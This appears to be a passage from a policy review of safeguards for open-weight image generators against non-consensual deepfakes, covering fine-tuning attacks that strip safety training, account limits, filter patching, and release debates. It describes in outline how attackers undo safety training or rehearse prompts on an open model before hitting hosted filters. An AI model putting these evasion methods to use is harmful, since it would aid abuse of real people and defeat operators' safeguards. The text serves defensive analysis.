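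Sharing matters less when every victim needs a separate modification. Thousands of people may download an adaptor of a film star, but probably only one person wants an adaptor of a particular neighbor, and that person has to train it themselves. Slowing down training could therefore prevent some of this abuse. This protection is weaker if the model accepts reference photographs, because one shared file that undoes the safety training could work for any victim.

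The other difficulty is that nobody notices failed attempts on a home computer. Resisting thousands of training steps may offer little protection, since Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether having to collect training data would slow attackers much, but for image models it seems unlikely to if 20 photographs are enough.

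Kang and colleagues are unusually frank about how little a delay can be worth. Some artists add tiny changes to their pictures before posting them, so that image generators can't edit them properly. Kang and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 to react more strongly to those changes. An attacker could undo a simple version of this retraining with one training pass over 73 paintings. When they trained the model against longer simulated attacks, the protection survived all 20 passes they tried, but the model reproduced ordinary pictures less accurately, with roughly three times the squared error. They call the result "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security", and warn that people who trust an overstated guarantee are worse off than people who know the protection is fragile. They didn't tune the attack to the defense, so the real delay may be shorter.

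### Accounts and patches on hosted services

An operator who runs the model can make failed attempts costly. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $d$ the chance that the operator notices a failed attempt and closes the account. If attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding before losing the account is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}$$

The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that sophisticated attackers get past AI safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, each would succeed about 7 percent of the time. If the operator notices 30 percent of failures and stops the attacker at the first one noticed, an attacker who keeps trying would succeed 19 percent of the time. If no failures are noticed, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be over 99 percent.

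Account limits work only if new accounts are hard to get. With five accounts, the attacker in this example succeeds 66 percent of the time. Requiring a verified phone number or payment card might therefore help as much as a somewhat better filter.

Delaying attackers also helps more when the operator can patch the filter. Suppose attackers take an average of 30 days to find a way past a filter, and the operator takes two days to fix the flaw. The filter is open to attack for 2 days out of every 32, or about 6 percent of the time. If a better filter doubles the search to 60 days, this falls to about 3 percent. With a downloaded model, the same improvement delays attackers by 30 days only once, and after that the attack works permanently on every existing copy.

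A company that offers both kinds of model can lose some of this advantage. Black Forest Labs runs FLUX.2 [pro] on its own servers, screens prompts, uploads and finished pictures, and may ban users who repeatedly break its rules. But an attacker could search for prompts privately on the open model, FLUX.2 [dev], then submit only the most promising ones to the hosted model. Those prompts would still have to get past the hosted filters, which include filters from Hive and Microsoft. A threat model for the hosted service should still assume that attackers can practice on the open model.

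### Proposed standards for open models

Casper and colleagues group the technical options into five kinds: curating the training data, training models to resist tampering, testing them under tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing copies after release. They also checked which measures developers had reported. Of six image and video models that people commonly use for deepfakes, only the technical reports for FLUX and Wan mention curating data for safety, and none of the six reports mentions any of the other four measures. The developers may have done more than they reported, and Black Forest Labs has since published much more about FLUX.2. Still, among all 16 models in the comparison, only gpt-oss's developer had reported tests under tampering.

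Tampering tests are the most obvious requirement, because they would fill the emptiest column for FLUX.2 and similar models. Kang and colleagues want each test to specify the kinds of attack and the computing budget. *SPQR* proposes that benchmarks also check whether a model stays safe after harmless fine-tuning. This check would be easy to add and doesn't require training on forbidden pictures.

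Releasing in stages lets a developer watch how people use a model before giving up control. The developer can give vetted testers early access or let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers who offer fine-tuning as a trial stage may not want to restrict the data customers use, so that they can see realistic misuse. For image models, this could mean helping someone make sexual pictures of a real victim, so a developer would have to block those attempts and learn from them.

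Another option is to keep some of the model's layers on a server. This works poorly for diffusion models because the user's computer and the server have to communicate at every denoising step. With 50 steps and a tenth of a second per exchange, each picture would take five seconds longer. If the hidden part is small, attackers may also be able to reconstruct it.

Hawkins and colleagues propose that platforms require anyone who uploads a model of a real person to provide evidence of consent. At the time of their study, CivitAI's rules focused on the pictures displayed on its website, so an uploader could comply by advertising a model with innocent examples.

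It is less clear who is responsible for what happens after release. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), which presents a method for erasing concepts, considers attackers who download the weights and remove external safeguards, but does not hold the provider responsible for what happens when someone changes the weights. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but it leaves the people who train and share adaptors out of the threat model, and they account for much of the known misuse. Kapoor and colleagues note that there are no established norms for dividing this responsibility, and ask developers to say which safeguards they have applied and which they leave to others.

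### Disagreement about release

Papers on open-weight models differ mainly over who bears the burden of proof. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that developers should release a model openly only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed. Above certain risk thresholds, only approved researchers could download the weights, through an application process much like the UK Biobank's for medical data. Other users could work with the model in a controlled environment without getting a copy. Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world may never get access to some models.

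Kapoor and colleagues put more of the burden on those who warn of risks, asking them to show what an open model adds to those risks. They emphasize what would be lost under closed release, including independent research, competition and the freedom to disagree with a company about what a model should refuse. They also doubt that restrictions on who may download a model can hold, and cite Meta's experience with its language model LLaMA in 2023. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* likewise calls open models the "lifeblood" of open research, but warns that they pose unique risks. Casper and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Kapoor's paper, don't settle whether models should be open. They think releasing some models might enable serious misuse, while withholding others might concentrate too much power.

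Özcan and colleagues write about the most advanced general-purpose models, where the feared harms include biological weapons and have mostly not happened yet. People are already using image models to cause harm. Kapoor and colleagues found that open models add considerably to the risk of sexual images made without consent, but they also argue that people will keep misusing the models already released, however well developers protect new ones.

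That argument is weaker if new models attract new misuse, and some evidence suggests they do. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads of models depicting real people jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released its first FLUX models. By December, 44 percent of the FLUX adaptors they examined on CivitAI depicted real people. Some of those uploaders would presumably have used Stable Diffusion otherwise, so the figures don't show how much abuse the release added. Still, they suggest that a developer can't ignore what a better model makes possible just because older ones are available.
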